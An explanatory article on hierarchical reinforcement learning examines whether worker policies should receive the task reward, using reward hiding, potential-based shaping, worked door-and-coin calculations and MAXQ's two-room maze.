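# Whether to give subordinate policies the top-level task reward

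## What does it mean to hide the task reward from a worker?

Hierarchical reinforcement learning trains software for long tasks by dividing the decisions between levels. A higher policy, the manager, picks an intermediate aim, and a lower policy, the worker, picks the individual actions meant to achieve it. The manager learns from the reward for the overall task. The designer can reward the worker for reaching the manager's aim, for success in the overall task, or for some sum of the two. This choice affects how fast the system learns and whether the worker does what the manager asked.

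### Terms

In reinforcement learning of any kind, an agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy. Training looks for a policy with a high return, which is the sum of all rewards from the present step on, with later rewards counting for less. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, their survey of the hierarchical branch of the field, define it in a form that amounts to

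return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to 1. The value function gives, for each state, the return to expect from there if the agent keeps to its policy. The advantage of an action is the return to expect after taking it minus the value of the state, so it measures how much better or worse that one action is than what the policy does on average.

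*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) illustrates the discount factor with an agent in a corridor of three squares. The episode ends when the agent steps off either end, but only one end gives a reward, of 1. With γ = 0, only the square next to the rewarded end has any value, because the agent counts only the immediate reward. With γ = 1, both directions are equally good from the middle square, since the agent can turn round and still get the full reward later. With γ = 0.9, a step from the middle square towards the reward is worth 0.9 and a step away from it is worth 0.73, so the wrong step has an advantage of about −0.17 if the agent otherwise acts perfectly.

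In a hierarchy, the manager acts by choosing a subgoal, which describes a result such as reaching a place or holding an object. The worker's policy takes the subgoal as an extra input, so the same worker acts differently under different subgoals. The manager chooses subgoals rarely, while the worker acts at every step. This arrangement involves two kinds of reward. The task reward comes from the environment, or from the principal, the person or organisation whose aim it expresses and for whom the manager acts. The system itself generates the subgoal reward when it checks whether the worker did what the manager asked. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to grasp, where the subgoal reward is positive whenever the hand holds the object, whatever the robot is supposed to do with it afterwards. Much of the literature calls the task reward extrinsic and the subgoal reward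 intrinsic.

### Three ways to reward a worker

A single formula covers the designs:

worker reward = task reward + α × subgoal reward

The number α is the subgoal weight. At α = 0, the worker receives only the task reward, and at any positive α it receives a mix of the two rewards. To reward it only for the subgoal, the designer must remove the task reward from the formula. A very large finite α only approximates this, because multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant doesn't change the best policy, so only the ratio of the two terms matters. For the same reason, a value of α means little without the scale of the two rewards. A subgoal weight of 1 is large in a game that gives a reward of 0.01 per point and negligible in one that gives 1,000.

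The table shows what the worker receives for one subtask when each reward is either 1 or 0 and α = 0.5 in the mixed case.

| Outcome | Subgoal reward only | Mixed reward | Task reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker reaches subgoal, task reward arrives | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Worker reaches subgoal, no task reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Worker misses subgoal, task reward arrives | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Worker misses subgoal, no task reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |

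The designs differ in the two middle rows. Following means acting to reach the subgoal, whether or not this serves the task. Independent pursuit means acting for the task reward, even where this departs from the subgoal. A worker that earns only the subgoal reward has an incentive only to follow. A worker that earns only the task reward will reach its subgoals when they happen to be on its path to that reward.

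Existing systems differ in the reward they give workers. The feudal networks of 2017 used a mixed reward, while the option-critic architecture of the same year uses only the task reward. Its manager chooses from a fixed number of sub-policies, called options, which all train on that reward. Murphy notes that this can work poorly when the task reward is sparse, and that the hierarchy can decay in two ways. The manager may learn to switch options at almost every step, or it may pick one option and keep it for the whole task. The first happens because single actions are enough to express the best policy, so the task reward doesn't favour dividing the work.

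Dayan and Hinton introduced the idea of rewarding a worker only for achieving its subgoal in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1992), and called it reward hiding. The paper appeared in the 1992 NIPS proceedings, which were published in 1993.

### The feudal maze

Dayan and Hinton modelled their system on a feudal fiefdom, which they regarded as one extreme among models of control. Managers have absolute power over the level below. They set its tasks, and only they reward or punish it. Each manager must also satisfy the manager above, so a policy in the middle of the hierarchy is both a worker and a manager.

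The test problem was a maze on a square grid, with a goal whose location the agent does not know at the start. Dayan and Hinton divided the maze into quarters and kept quartering each area until they reached single squares. The maze they draw has 8×8 squares and a U-shaped barrier. It forms one area at level 0, four at level 1, sixteen at level 2 and 64 single squares at level 3. Every area larger than a single square has its own manager.

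The five commands are the four compass directions and *. A direction means "move to the neighbouring area on that side", and * means "search for the goal inside the present area". Only * is available at the top level, because the maze as a whole has no neighbour to move to. The bottom level has only the four directions, because there is nothing to search inside one square.

A single step of the agent runs through all the levels. The top manager has a standing command to search the maze. Given that command and the quarter the agent is in, it chooses a command for the next level, such as "south". The manager of that quarter takes "south" as part of its state, along with which of its four sub-areas the agent occupies, and chooses its own command. The manager of that sub-area does the same and chooses a move of one square, which the agent then makes. Each manager chooses at random but favors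 commands with better Q-values, which here estimate the length of the path that follows a command. Once a manager has issued a command, the levels below keep control until the agent crosses a border at that manager's scale.

When a move crosses a border at several levels at once, the system updates the estimates at each of those levels, but only on the unusual condition that all the lower levels carried out their orders. If the top manager commands south and the agent goes east, whatever happens next is evidence about going east, but an update would count it as evidence about going south. Dayan and Hinton wrote that a higher level should learn only from "the fruits of the honest labour of sub-managers". They added that the scheme needs a time-out, because a manager can order the impossible, such as a search for the goal in a region that does not contain it, and control would otherwise never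 return.

### Reward hiding and information hiding

Under reward hiding, a worker is rewarded for meeting the subgoal its manager sets, whether or not that helps the manager meet its own goal. Suppose a manager receives the command "south" from above and tells the worker below it to go east. If the agent ends up south by accident, the manager's goal is met, but the worker earns nothing because it missed its subgoal. If the agent goes east, the worker earns its full reward, even if east leads to a dead end. The manager's mistake reduces only the manager's own reward from above.

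The argument for hiding the task reward is that it lets a worker develop skills before the agent can solve the task. Early in training, the agent has almost never reached the goal, so the task reward provides almost no information. Subgoals, however, succeed and fail all the time. A worker that learns only from them can become competent at crossing from one area to another before anyone has reached the goal, even while its manager is still setting poor subgoals. If the worker shared the task reward, it would have little to learn from at first and would sometimes be penalized for carrying out a bad command well. In their runs, Dayan and Hinton observed that the system first learned entirely from the bottom up, as this argument suggests and as one would also expect from the update condition. Later, the top levels found suitable commands, which was comparatively easy because a coarse map has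 few states, and their learning began to guide the rest.

The second principle, information hiding, concerns what each level observes. A manager knows the state only at the level of detail at which it makes its own choices. The worker does not know what command its manager received, and the level above does not know how the manager carried out that command. But a manager does need to know whether its worker met the conditions of the subgoal and roughly what it cost.

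Reward hiding and information hiding are easy to confuse because the maze system uses both, but a designer can adopt either without the other. A worker can be given the full task description but no reward for advancing the task, or a share of the task reward but no description of the task. Only reward hiding determines the worker's incentive; information hiding limits how the worker can act on that incentive.

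### What the experiment compared

Dayan and Hinton tested the system on a 32×32 maze against ordinary one-step Q-learning, which is "flat" because a single learner works at one level and receives the task reward for every move. Throughout training, they counted the steps the agent needed to reach the goal, averaged over all possible testing locations. Then they moved the goal and let both systems learn again.

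The feudal system was slower than the flat learner at first. It wasted many moves that did not carry out the command from above, and it had to learn not to order impossible moves or search in the wrong places. Later it reached the goal much faster than the flat learner. Dayan and Hinton attribute this to exploration, since a high level that settles on a part of the maze can send the agent there directly. The pattern was similar after the goal moved. The feudal system was slow to stop searching the old location, but once it did, it explored efficiently because its lower levels still knew how to get around. Across mazes of different sizes, it tended to overtake the flat learner after fewer iterations when the maze was harder.

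They warned that they had made little effort to tune the learning parameters and that readers should interpret the curves with care. A larger limitation, for the question of how to reward a worker, is that the experiment compares a feudal hierarchy only with a flat learner, which has no workers. It doesn't test a feudal system whose workers also earn the task reward. The feudal system's speed late in training may therefore come from hiding that reward, or from exploring at several scales, which a hierarchy with shared reward might do as well.

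### The costs they admitted

A worker under reward hiding has to learn every subtask its manager might set, useful or not. The maze system learned how to go east from one quarter of the maze to the next even when no route to the goal led that way. Going by the description of the 8×8 maze, a flat learner needs 256 estimates, one for each of four moves on 64 squares. The sixteen smallest areas of the feudal system alone need 1,280, because each area has an estimate for every combination of four squares, five commands and four moves. Dayan and Hinton call the approach very inefficient for some tasks and recommend it for environments in which the tasks can change. The extra skills are useful there, as they were in the maze when the goal moved.

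Dayan and Hinton also concede that a worker that knew the higher task could in some cases bypass its manager "with advantage". They list this among the disadvantages of hiding information, but revealing the task would not be enough to fix it. Under reward hiding, a worker that knew a better route would get no reward for taking it if the route missed the subgoal, so the designer would also have to reward the worker for the task itself. Dayan and Hinton reply that if every worker had to take the higher tasks into account, each would have a state space as large as the whole problem, and the hierarchy would lose its purpose.

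They consider the manager's coarse view a more serious problem. The result of a command depends on exactly where in an area the agent stands, but the manager sees only the area. To the manager, the same command in the same state therefore has different results for no visible reason, which can make a problem impossible to solve. As a remedy, they point to a method that detects such places and switches to a finer grid there.

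The finished policy's moves were generally correct except on the right-hand side of the barrier, but at one square the agent went north when south would have been better. Dayan and Hinton attribute this to how they had divided the maze. Murphy notes more generally that when each level learns for its own local goal, the combined policy may be worse than the best flat policy. One reason is that the subgoal reward leaves out the exit value, which is the task reward still available from the state where a subtask ends.

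### An early case with shared reward

Dayan and Hinton mention one independent piece of work that tried both hidden and shared reward, Jameson's *Reinforcement Control with Hierarchical Backpropagated Adaptive Critics*. They date it 1992, but a manuscript with the same title is dated March 1990 (Jameson, 1990). The task is to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right, without running off the end of the track. The pole needs quick corrections, while the cart drifts slowly, so the problem has two natural timescales. Jameson's manager acted once for every 40 worker actions and passed down one number, which he called the plan.

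In the hidden version, the plan was an angle for the pole, and the worker's only signal was a penalty equal to the squared difference between that angle and the actual one. Only the manager received the environment's signal, which also depended on the cart's position. Jameson first trained the worker on random plans, then froze it and trained the manager to keep the cart centred. Nine of ten runs succeeded. A single-level controller of the same type that also made corrections 50 times a second succeeded in six of thirty runs.

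For the shared version, Jameson gave the worker the same reward as the manager. Eventually the plans stopped noticeably affecting what the worker did. Its reward had no term for following them, so the worker treated them as what Jameson calls "disturbances to be rejected". He then added a training term that forced the worker's forecast of its own future reward to depend on the plan. With this term, the worker reliably responded to plans while keeping the pole up. In several runs it held the pole at an angle proportional to the plan, as in the hidden version. But the manager could use the responses in only five of fifteen runs. In the failed runs, the responses commonly covered too little of the range of states the manager needed.

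Dayan and Hinton describe both of Jameson's systems as having learned to balance the pole "very effectively". The 1990 manuscript supports this for the hidden version but much less for the shared one, though the version they cite may have had better results. The numbers are at most suggestive as a comparison of rewards, because the runs are few and the extra term in the shared version is itself a disturbance. Jameson also knew in advance that the pole's angle was the right thing to command and built that into the hidden version, while the worker in the shared version had to learn by itself how to use the plan.

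## When does a worker paid in both rewards stop following its subgoal?

Jameson's worker stopped responding to plans because its reward didn't depend on them. A mixed reward gives the worker something to gain by following its subgoal, but the worker may gain more from the task reward by doing something else. The subgoal weight α needed to keep the worker following its subgoal depends on how much task reward it loses by doing so and on how far ahead its return extends. A small example shows both effects.

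### The door and the coin

Suppose a manager tells its worker to reach a door. A task reward of 10 lies 60 steps beyond the door and can't be reached any other way. A coin worth a task reward of 1 lies in the other direction, and the door closes permanently if the worker goes for the coin. Reaching the door earns the worker a subgoal reward of α. For simplicity, assume the worker would get the coin or α immediately, so only the 10 needs discounting. The principal prefers the reward of 10 to the coin, so the manager's instruction is a good one.

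The coin gives the worker a return of 1. The door gives it α plus the door's exit value, discounted to the present. The worker therefore follows its order when

α > 1 − exit value of the door

If the designer treats the subtask as its own episode and cuts off the worker's return at the subgoal deadline, the exit reward doesn't count, and the worker follows the subgoal only when α exceeds 1. If the return continues past the deadline with a discount factor of 0.95, the exit reward of 10 is worth 10 × 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.46, so the worker follows when α exceeds about 0.54. With a discount factor of 0.99, the exit reward is worth about 5.47, more than the coin, so the worker goes to the door at any α, even 0. Under reward hiding, the coin earns the worker nothing, so it always follows the subgoal.

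A worker with a discount factor of 0.95 prefers the reward of 10 to the coin only if the reward lies within 44 steps of the door, whereas at 0.99 it can be 229 steps away. In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017) fixed the worker's discount factor at 0.95 in most of their Atari experiments and tried 0.95 and 0.99 for the manager. On Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very sparse, they used 0.99 for the worker and 0.999 for the manager. They consider it an advantage that the worker can focus on immediate rewards while the manager considers longer-term ones, but in the door example this difference causes conflict. A manager at 0.99 values the route through the door at 5.47 and orders it, while a worker at 0.95 values the same route at 0.46 and needs α to make up the shortfall against the coin.

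The threshold also rises as the subgoal gets harder. If half of the attempts to reach the door fail and earn nothing, a worker with a cut-off return needs an α above 2. If the door takes ten steps longer to reach than the coin, a discount factor of 0.95 multiplies α by 0.60 and raises the threshold from 1 to 1.67.

### When the manager is wrong

If there is nothing behind the door instead of the 10, the manager has made a mistake, and the principal would be better off with the coin. The door's exit value is then 0 however far the return extends, so every worker with a mixed reward follows the subgoal only when α exceeds 1. A worker under reward hiding still goes to the door and collects no task reward.

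The table gives the values of α for which each worker serves the principal, meaning that it goes to the door when the 10 is there and takes the coin when it isn't.

| Worker | 10 behind the door | Nothing behind the door | Right in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal reward only | always | never | never |
| Mixed, return cut at the deadline | α above 1 | α below 1 | no α |
| Mixed, discount factor 0.95 | α above 0.54 | α below 1 | α between 0.54 and 1 |
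| Mixed, discount factor 0.99 | any α | α below 1 | α below 1 |

All of this assumes that the worker's value estimates are accurate. The worker must know what is behind the door and whether the system will go on to fetch it, which depends on the manager's later orders. The room for error depends heavily on the discount factor. At α = 0.6 and a discount factor of 0.95, the door is worth 1.06, so a worker that underestimates it by 0.07 takes the coin and loses the 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the door is worth 6.07, and the worker would have to underestimate it by more than 5 to make the same mistake. Overestimates matter too, because a worker that wrongly expects a 10 behind an empty door will carry out the mistaken order.

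A worker may take the coin for either of two reasons, and its movements alone don't show which. It may give up a reward of 10 for a reward of 1 because its horizon is too short, which harms the task. Or it may have learned that the door leads nowhere, in which case taking the coin corrects the manager's mistake. Raising α above 1 stops the worker from taking the coin in either case. Extending its horizon prevents only the short-sighted choice, so it is the better remedy where the worker can learn good estimates. That condition may not hold, because the worker then has to predict events 60 steps away, the kind of burden that Dayan and Hinton wanted to spare it.

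### A bonus that cannot buy obedience

For one class of subgoal reward, α has no threshold at all. The result comes from the study of reward shaping, the practice of adding an extra reward to speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged. Their answer uses a potential, a function Φ that assigns a number to every state, for instance according to how close it is to the goal. On a move from state s to state s′, the agent receives the extra reward

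F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor the agent learns with. Whatever Φ is, a policy that is optimal with this bonus is also optimal without it, and the reverse. The form is also necessary unless one assumes more about the task. In the restatement by Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the only other change that is safe in general is to rescale or shift the whole reward.

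The proof is short. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel. If Φ is bounded, the discount shrinks the first term on the right to zero as the number of steps grows, leaving −Φ(s₀). The agent was in s₀ before it made any choice, so the bonus adds the same amount to every policy's return. In a task that ends, the same holds if the final state has a potential of 0.

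To reward the door in this way, Φ is set to α once the worker has reached the door and to 0 everywhere else, including the state in which the task ends. With α = 2 and a discount factor of 0.95, reaching the door earns 0.95 × 2 − 0 = 1.90. Each step on the far side then earns 0.95 × 2 − 2 = −0.10, except the last step, into the final state, which earns −2. Discounted back to the moment when the worker reached the door, these penalties total 1.90 and exactly cancel the bonus. The worker still compares 0.46 with 1, so it takes the coin. At α = 2,000, the bonus and the discounted penalties are both 1,900. A subgoal reward of this form, added to the task reward over the whole task, therefore can't make the worker follow the subgoal at any α. At a discount factor of 0.99 the worker goes to the door, but it would do so without the bonus.

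The bonus can speed up learning. Bahrpeyma recounts that Wiewiora proved in 2003 that, for simple table-based learners and the usual ways of choosing actions, a fixed potential has the same effect as starting the value estimates at Φ instead of 0. A manager that rewards its worker through a potential is in effect giving it a first guess about which states are valuable, which the worker can revise from its own experience.

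For most users of reward shaping, this is the point of the theorem. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres' radius around its starting point. With a potential-based bonus, the agent would lose as much by riding away as it would gain by riding back. But a designer who wants a worker to follow its subgoal even when its own estimate of the task reward favours something else needs a bonus that can change the optimal policy. By the necessity half of the theorem, almost any bonus without the potential form will do that in some task.

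### Cutting the return at the deadline

The cancellation works only if the worker's return covers the whole task. If the return stops after T steps, the bonuses add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), whose first term depends on where the worker ends up.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that this term can make an agent prefer the worse outcome. In the paper's example, an agent can end an episode in one of two states. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. Starting from a potential of 0, the agent receives 100 + 10γ in the first state and 1,000γ in the second, so it prefers the second whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

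The same thing happens when a worker's return ends on arrival at the door. The return includes the 1.90 bonus but none of the deductions beyond the door, and because 1.90 is more than 1, the worker follows the subgoal. Ending the return there turns the potential-based bonus into an ordinary subgoal reward, with a threshold of about 1.05 instead of 1.

Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to 0 at whatever state a trajectory stops in, even if the same state keeps its usual potential in trajectories that pass through it. This restores the theorem, but it doesn't keep a worker with a subgoal deadline on its subgoal. Reaching the door now earns 0.95 × 0 − 0 = 0, so the worker takes the coin at any α. The bonus no longer changes which choice is best in the worker's problem, but that problem still ends at the door, and within it the coin is the best choice. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in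 Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes a further difficulty. If a task's only reward comes at the goal, this remedy gives all trajectories that stop short of the goal the same return. A worker whose subtasks nearly always end before any task reward arrives would therefore get the same total for a good attempt as for a bad one.

The leftover term shrinks the longer the return runs before the cut. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents on small grid mazes with a limit of 324 steps and a discount factor of 0.99. Since 0.99³²⁴ is about 0.04, running out of time could shift the return by at most 4% of the largest potential. With the same discount factor, a ten-step subtask leaves a term of about 90% of the potential. The guarantee therefore fails most badly under short deadlines, which are common in hierarchies.

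### When the orders change

A manager issues a series of subgoals, so a potential that depends on the current subgoal changes during the task. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the theorem to this case. They let the potential depend on time as well as on the state:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here the agent arrives in s at time t and in s′ at time t′. Each potential still appears in the sum twice with the same value, so all the potentials cancel as before except the starting state's.

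One experiment used a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. The agent lost 1 per step and gained 100 at the goal. In one version, every state the agent entered received a new random potential between 0 and 50. In the other, the potential was a random number between 0 and the current distance to the goal, which tended to reward moving away from the goal. Neither potential converged. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes, the agents in both versions still learned the 41-step route, but they took longer than an agent with no bonus.

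The times in the formula matter for a hierarchy because the manager changes the subgoal. Suppose a worker has reached a potential of 2 under one subgoal, and the manager then issues a new one under which the worker's current position has a potential of 0. The formula requires the bonus for that step to use the new potential for the state the worker has just entered, which takes back the worker's earlier gain. A programmer could easily calculate each difference under a single subgoal instead. The worker would then keep its gain from every completed subgoal, and the bonus would again reward it for following subgoals.

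### The subgoal rewards designers use

The most common subgoal rewards lack the potential form, so a large enough α can make the worker follow its subgoal. The plain bonus for reaching the door is one example, because nothing cancels it later. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines reward functions written by language models, notes that a bonus given only once does not accumulate endlessly but can still change which trajectory the agent prefers. Bonuses given at every step are worse in tasks that end, because they can favour longer trajectories.

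Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, use such a per-step reward. At each step their worker receives minus its distance from the commanded state, so every step of a detour lowers its total reward, and coming back doesn't recover the loss. Their worker never receives the task reward, so no other reward competes with the subgoal. Feudal networks give the worker both rewards. Their subgoal reward at each step is based on the cosine between the worker's recent movement and the commanded direction, which isn't a difference of potentials either.

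A third type rewards progress towards the subgoal and ignores retreat, as the bicycle experiment did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate the return from this bonus in one of their mazes. An agent that shuttles between two neighbouring squares needs six actions per round, including the turns, and receives a bonus of about 0.118 each time. With a discount factor of 0.99, shuttling forever yields about 2.0, while reaching the goal yields at most 1. None of their 20 runs with this bonus learned the task. With a potential based on the shortest-path distance to the goal, agents in a maze with a lava barrier learned faster than agents with no bonus. These agents had no manager, but a worker that receives a progress reward for its subgoal could also get stuck shuttling back and forth.

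However, the theorem does not cover behaviour during learning. In the lava maze, Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried a potential based on straight-line distance, which is −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. Because every final state must have a potential of 0, a fatal step into the lava halfway along adds about +0.5 to the reward, while the best step towards the goal adds about +0.12. The optimal policy still avoids the lava, but early in training, agents trained with this potential died in it more than twice as often.

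Designers can also write subgoal rewards in potential-based form. Klassen describes a grid from the 1999 paper in which the agent must collect four numbered flags in order before it goes to the goal, and the potential rises by a fixed amount with each flag. Since the task requires the flags, the bonus for collecting them never conflicts with the task reward. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lets the potential depend on all the states the agent has visited, so that it can reflect which subgoals are complete, and proves that the optimal policy still doesn't change. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, converted exploration bonuses to potential form, which kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy in two small test environments. Converting the bonus for following a manager's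 orders in the same way would remove any effect it had on the worker's optimal policy.

### Scale and frequency

The thresholds of 1 and 0.54 apply to a subgoal reward that arrives once and has a size of 1 before weighting. With other kinds of subgoal reward, the same α can have a very different effect. Suppose the worker's subgoal reward at each of ten steps is minus its distance from the door in metres, and going for the coin keeps it on average 5 metres farther away. The detour then reduces the unweighted subgoal reward by 50, so an α just over 0.02 outweighs the coin. If the distance is measured in centimetres, the threshold falls to 0.0002.

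The frequency of a reward matters as much as its size, because small rewards at every step add up. A reward of 1 per step has a return of 20 at a discount factor of 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. A dense subgoal reward can therefore outweigh a rare task reward even at a small α. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a robot footballer that is rewarded for scoring and, to help it learn, for getting the ball. The rewards for touching the ball add up to more than a goal is worth, so the robot "vibrates" against the ball and never tries to score.

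Clipping the task reward, a common practice, also changes the threshold. Vezhnevets and colleagues drew α at random between 0 and 1 and clipped the Atari task reward to the range from −1 to 1. Such clipping would make the 10 behind the door count as 1, the same as the coin. For a worker with a discount factor of 0.95, the threshold would rise from 0.54 to 0.95. A worker with a discount factor of 0.99, which previously needed no bonus, would follow only when α exceeded 0.45. A manager that learned from the clipped reward would value the distant prize below the coin and stop ordering the worker to the door.

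Another common step is to divide the reward by a running estimate of its scale. If the designer adds the two rewards before dividing, a large subgoal reward shrinks both without changing their ratio. Normalising each return separately before adding them, as the later hierarchical system Director does, makes their weights easier to compare, but the designer still can't tell from them how much task reward the worker loses by following a particular order.

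### Before anyone has found a task reward

Early in training on a sparse task, the task reward has been 0 at every step so far. The worker's mixed reward is then α times the subgoal reward, so for any positive α the worker behaves as it would under reward hiding. Nachum and colleagues use this period to start training their worker on its distance to the commanded state, well before the task reward gives it any useful signal. The equivalence fails if the task reward is nonzero from the start, as in Devlin and Kudenko's maze, where every step gives a reward of −1.

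Whether a worker follows its subgoal at the door can change as it learns. Take α = 0.7 and a discount factor of 0.95. Before the worker has found either the coin or the 10, it follows the subgoal, because only the door gives a reward. Once it has found the coin but not the 10, it stops following, because theağdoor is worth 0.7 and the coin is worth 1. If it later finds the 10, the door is worth 1.16 and it follows again. But it may never find the 10, because the only route leads through the door it has stopped using. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 doesn't help at this stage, because a longer horizon adds nothing to the value of a reward the worker has never received.

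An α above 1 keeps the worker going to the door, which gives the system a chance to find the 10, but the worker misses the coin whenever the manager is wrong. The designer could start with α above 1 and lower it later. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a single-agent method, published by Behboudian and others in 2022, that shrinks the extra reward over time to restore the original optimal policy by the end of training. If α were lowered all the way to 0 here, a worker with a discount factor of 0.95 would take the coin even when it knew about the 10. In this example the designer would have to stop somewhere between 0.54 and 1, and finding that range requires knowing what is behind the door.

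## What goes wrong when a worker cannot see what comes after its subtask?

In the door example, the worker could collect the coin during its subtask, while the 10 came only afterwards, as part of the door's exit value. Without discounting, any task return splits in the same way:

task return = reward during the subtask + exit value

A designer can give a worker the task reward during the subtask but withhold the exit value, as MAXQ does. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2008; journal version 2000), the programmer specifies three things for each subtask: a test for when it is over, a list of the actions or smaller subtasks it may use, and a pseudo-reward for each state in which it can end. The worker receives the task reward at every step and the pseudo-reward at the end, and its return counts nothing after that.

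The pseudo-reward can serve as a subgoal reward. Dietterich usually gives 0 to the endings that count as success and a fixed penalty, such as −100, to all others. If each move has a reward of −1, the worker gives up its subgoal only when reaching it would take over 100 more moves than reaching some other ending. The pseudo-reward can also serve as the exit value if the programmer sets it to the task reward still to come after each ending.

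When a worker cannot see the exit value, the manager still uses it. In Dietterich's main example, a taxi on a 5×5 grid fetches a passenger and delivers them, with a reward of −1 for each action and 20 for the delivery. Suppose that fetching the passenger takes two actions and delivering them takes eight. The manager adds the value of fetching, −2, to its own estimate of the exit value, 20 − 8 = 12, and gets 10. The worker that fetches the passenger has only the −2, which is enough because fetching always ends in the same state, with the passenger in the taxi at the pick-up point. The exit value matters to the worker when its subtask can end in several different states.

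### The two-room maze

Dietterich distinguishes two kinds of optimal policy in a hierarchy. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the highest task return of any policy the hierarchy allows. A recursively optimal policy only has to be the best at each subtask on its own, given the policies of the subtasks below it. MAXQ's learning algorithm provably converges to a recursively optimal policy, which may be much worse than a hierarchically optimal one.

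He shows the difference with a robot that starts in the left of two rooms and must reach a goal in the right one. It can move north, south or east, and each move costs 1. Two doors connect the rooms. The first subtask, Exit, ends when the robot goes through either door, and the second takes it to the goal. The programmer gives both exits a pseudo-reward of 0. But the goal is two moves from the upper exit and six from the lower one, so the exits are worth −2 and −6.

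Take a starting cell that is three moves from the lower exit and five from the upper.

| Route | Reward during Exit | Exit value | Task return | Worker's return, both pseudo-rewards 0 | Worker's return, pseudo-rewards −2 and −6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper door | −5 | −2 | −7 | −5 | −7 |
| Lower door | −3 | −6 | −9 | −3 | −9 |

With pseudo-rewards of 0, the worker takes the lower door and the robot needs nine moves instead of seven. This policy is recursively optimal, because leaving by the nearest door completes Exit in the fewest moves. It isn't hierarchically optimal, because the hierarchy also allows a policy that always leaves by the upper door. With pseudo-rewards of −2 and −6, the worker's return equals the task return on both routes, so it takes the upper door. In this maze, no policy does better than this one, even without the hierarchy.

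The worker that takes the lower door already follows its subgoal perfectly, so a larger subgoal weight would not help. Both doors satisfy the subgoal, so any bonus for satisfying it adds the same amount to both routes. The loss comes from a choice that the subgoal leaves open but that matters to the principal. It can be as large as the difference between the exit values, which is only 4 here, but the worker would still take the lower door if it led to a detour of 1,000 moves.

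Dietterich says that nobody had noticed the problem before because earlier work had focused on subtasks with a single final state. The manager could give a narrower order, such as "leave by the upper door". Dietterich suggests that a programmer could define a few versions of a subtask with different pseudo-rewards and let the system learn which to use. The manager, which has the exit values, then chooses the door, but the system must learn a policy for each version. Even naming the door may not be enough, because a state includes more than a position. If the robot used fuel, two routes to the same door could leave it with different amounts in the tank.

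### Finding the right exit values

The repair works only if the programmer knows that the exits are worth −2 and −6, and those values depend on what the robot will do in the right room. Dietterich admits that, in general, the programmer has to guess the value of the best policy at every state where the subtask can end.

The exit values also change with the task. Suppose the goal moves so that the upper exit is worth −6 and the lower exit −2. From the same starting cell, a worker with the old pseudo-rewards still takes the upper door, and the robot needs 11 moves instead of the 5 it would need through the lower door. A worker with pseudo-rewards of 0 would have chosen the lower door, so outdated exit values can be worse than setting them all to 0.

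Instead of relying on guessed exit values, a planner can re-estimate them. Dean and Lin (1995), in *Decomposition Techniques for Planning in Stochastic Domains*, split a planning problem into local decision problems, solve each separately and combine the solutions. In Dietterich's account, their iterative method starts with guessed exit values, solves all the subtasks, calculates what each exit is worth under the resulting policy, and solves the subtasks again with the new values. In the two-room maze, the first pass sends the robot to the nearest door but also finds the shortest paths in the right-hand room. These paths give exit values of −2 and −6, and the second pass uses them to choose the correct door. With three rooms in a row, the first room may need a third pass, because its exit values after the first pass reflect a poor policy in the middle room.

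Dietterich says Dean and Lin proved that these repetitions lead to a hierarchically optimal policy, but he later calls the result recursively optimal. Each pass solves the whole hierarchy again, and he warns that this isn't always faster than solving the original problem without a hierarchy.

Dietterich also proposes re-estimating the pseudo-rewards during learning. Whenever a subtask ends, the system would move the final state's pseudo-reward towards the manager's current estimate of that state's value. This gives each exit its own value only if the worker observes everything that the value depends on. Suppose the worker in the left room doesn't observe the goal's position, and the goal is near the upper exit half the time and near the lower exit the other half. Both pseudo-rewards then settle at −4, the average of −2 and −6, and the worker takes the nearest door, just as it did with pseudo-rewards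 of 0. Dietterich suggests monitoring how much the values behind such an average vary, since a large spread means that the worker's observations omit something important.

Even correct pseudo-rewards can distort the manager's estimates if it includes them. With a pseudo-reward of −2 at the upper door, the worker's return from the starting cell is −7. If the manager used this as the value of Exit and added −2 for the walk to the goal, it would get −9 for a route that takes seven moves. MAXQ therefore keeps two estimates for each subtask. The worker chooses actions using the estimate that includes the pseudo-reward, and the manager uses the one that leaves it out.

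### Subgoals that are too easy to meet

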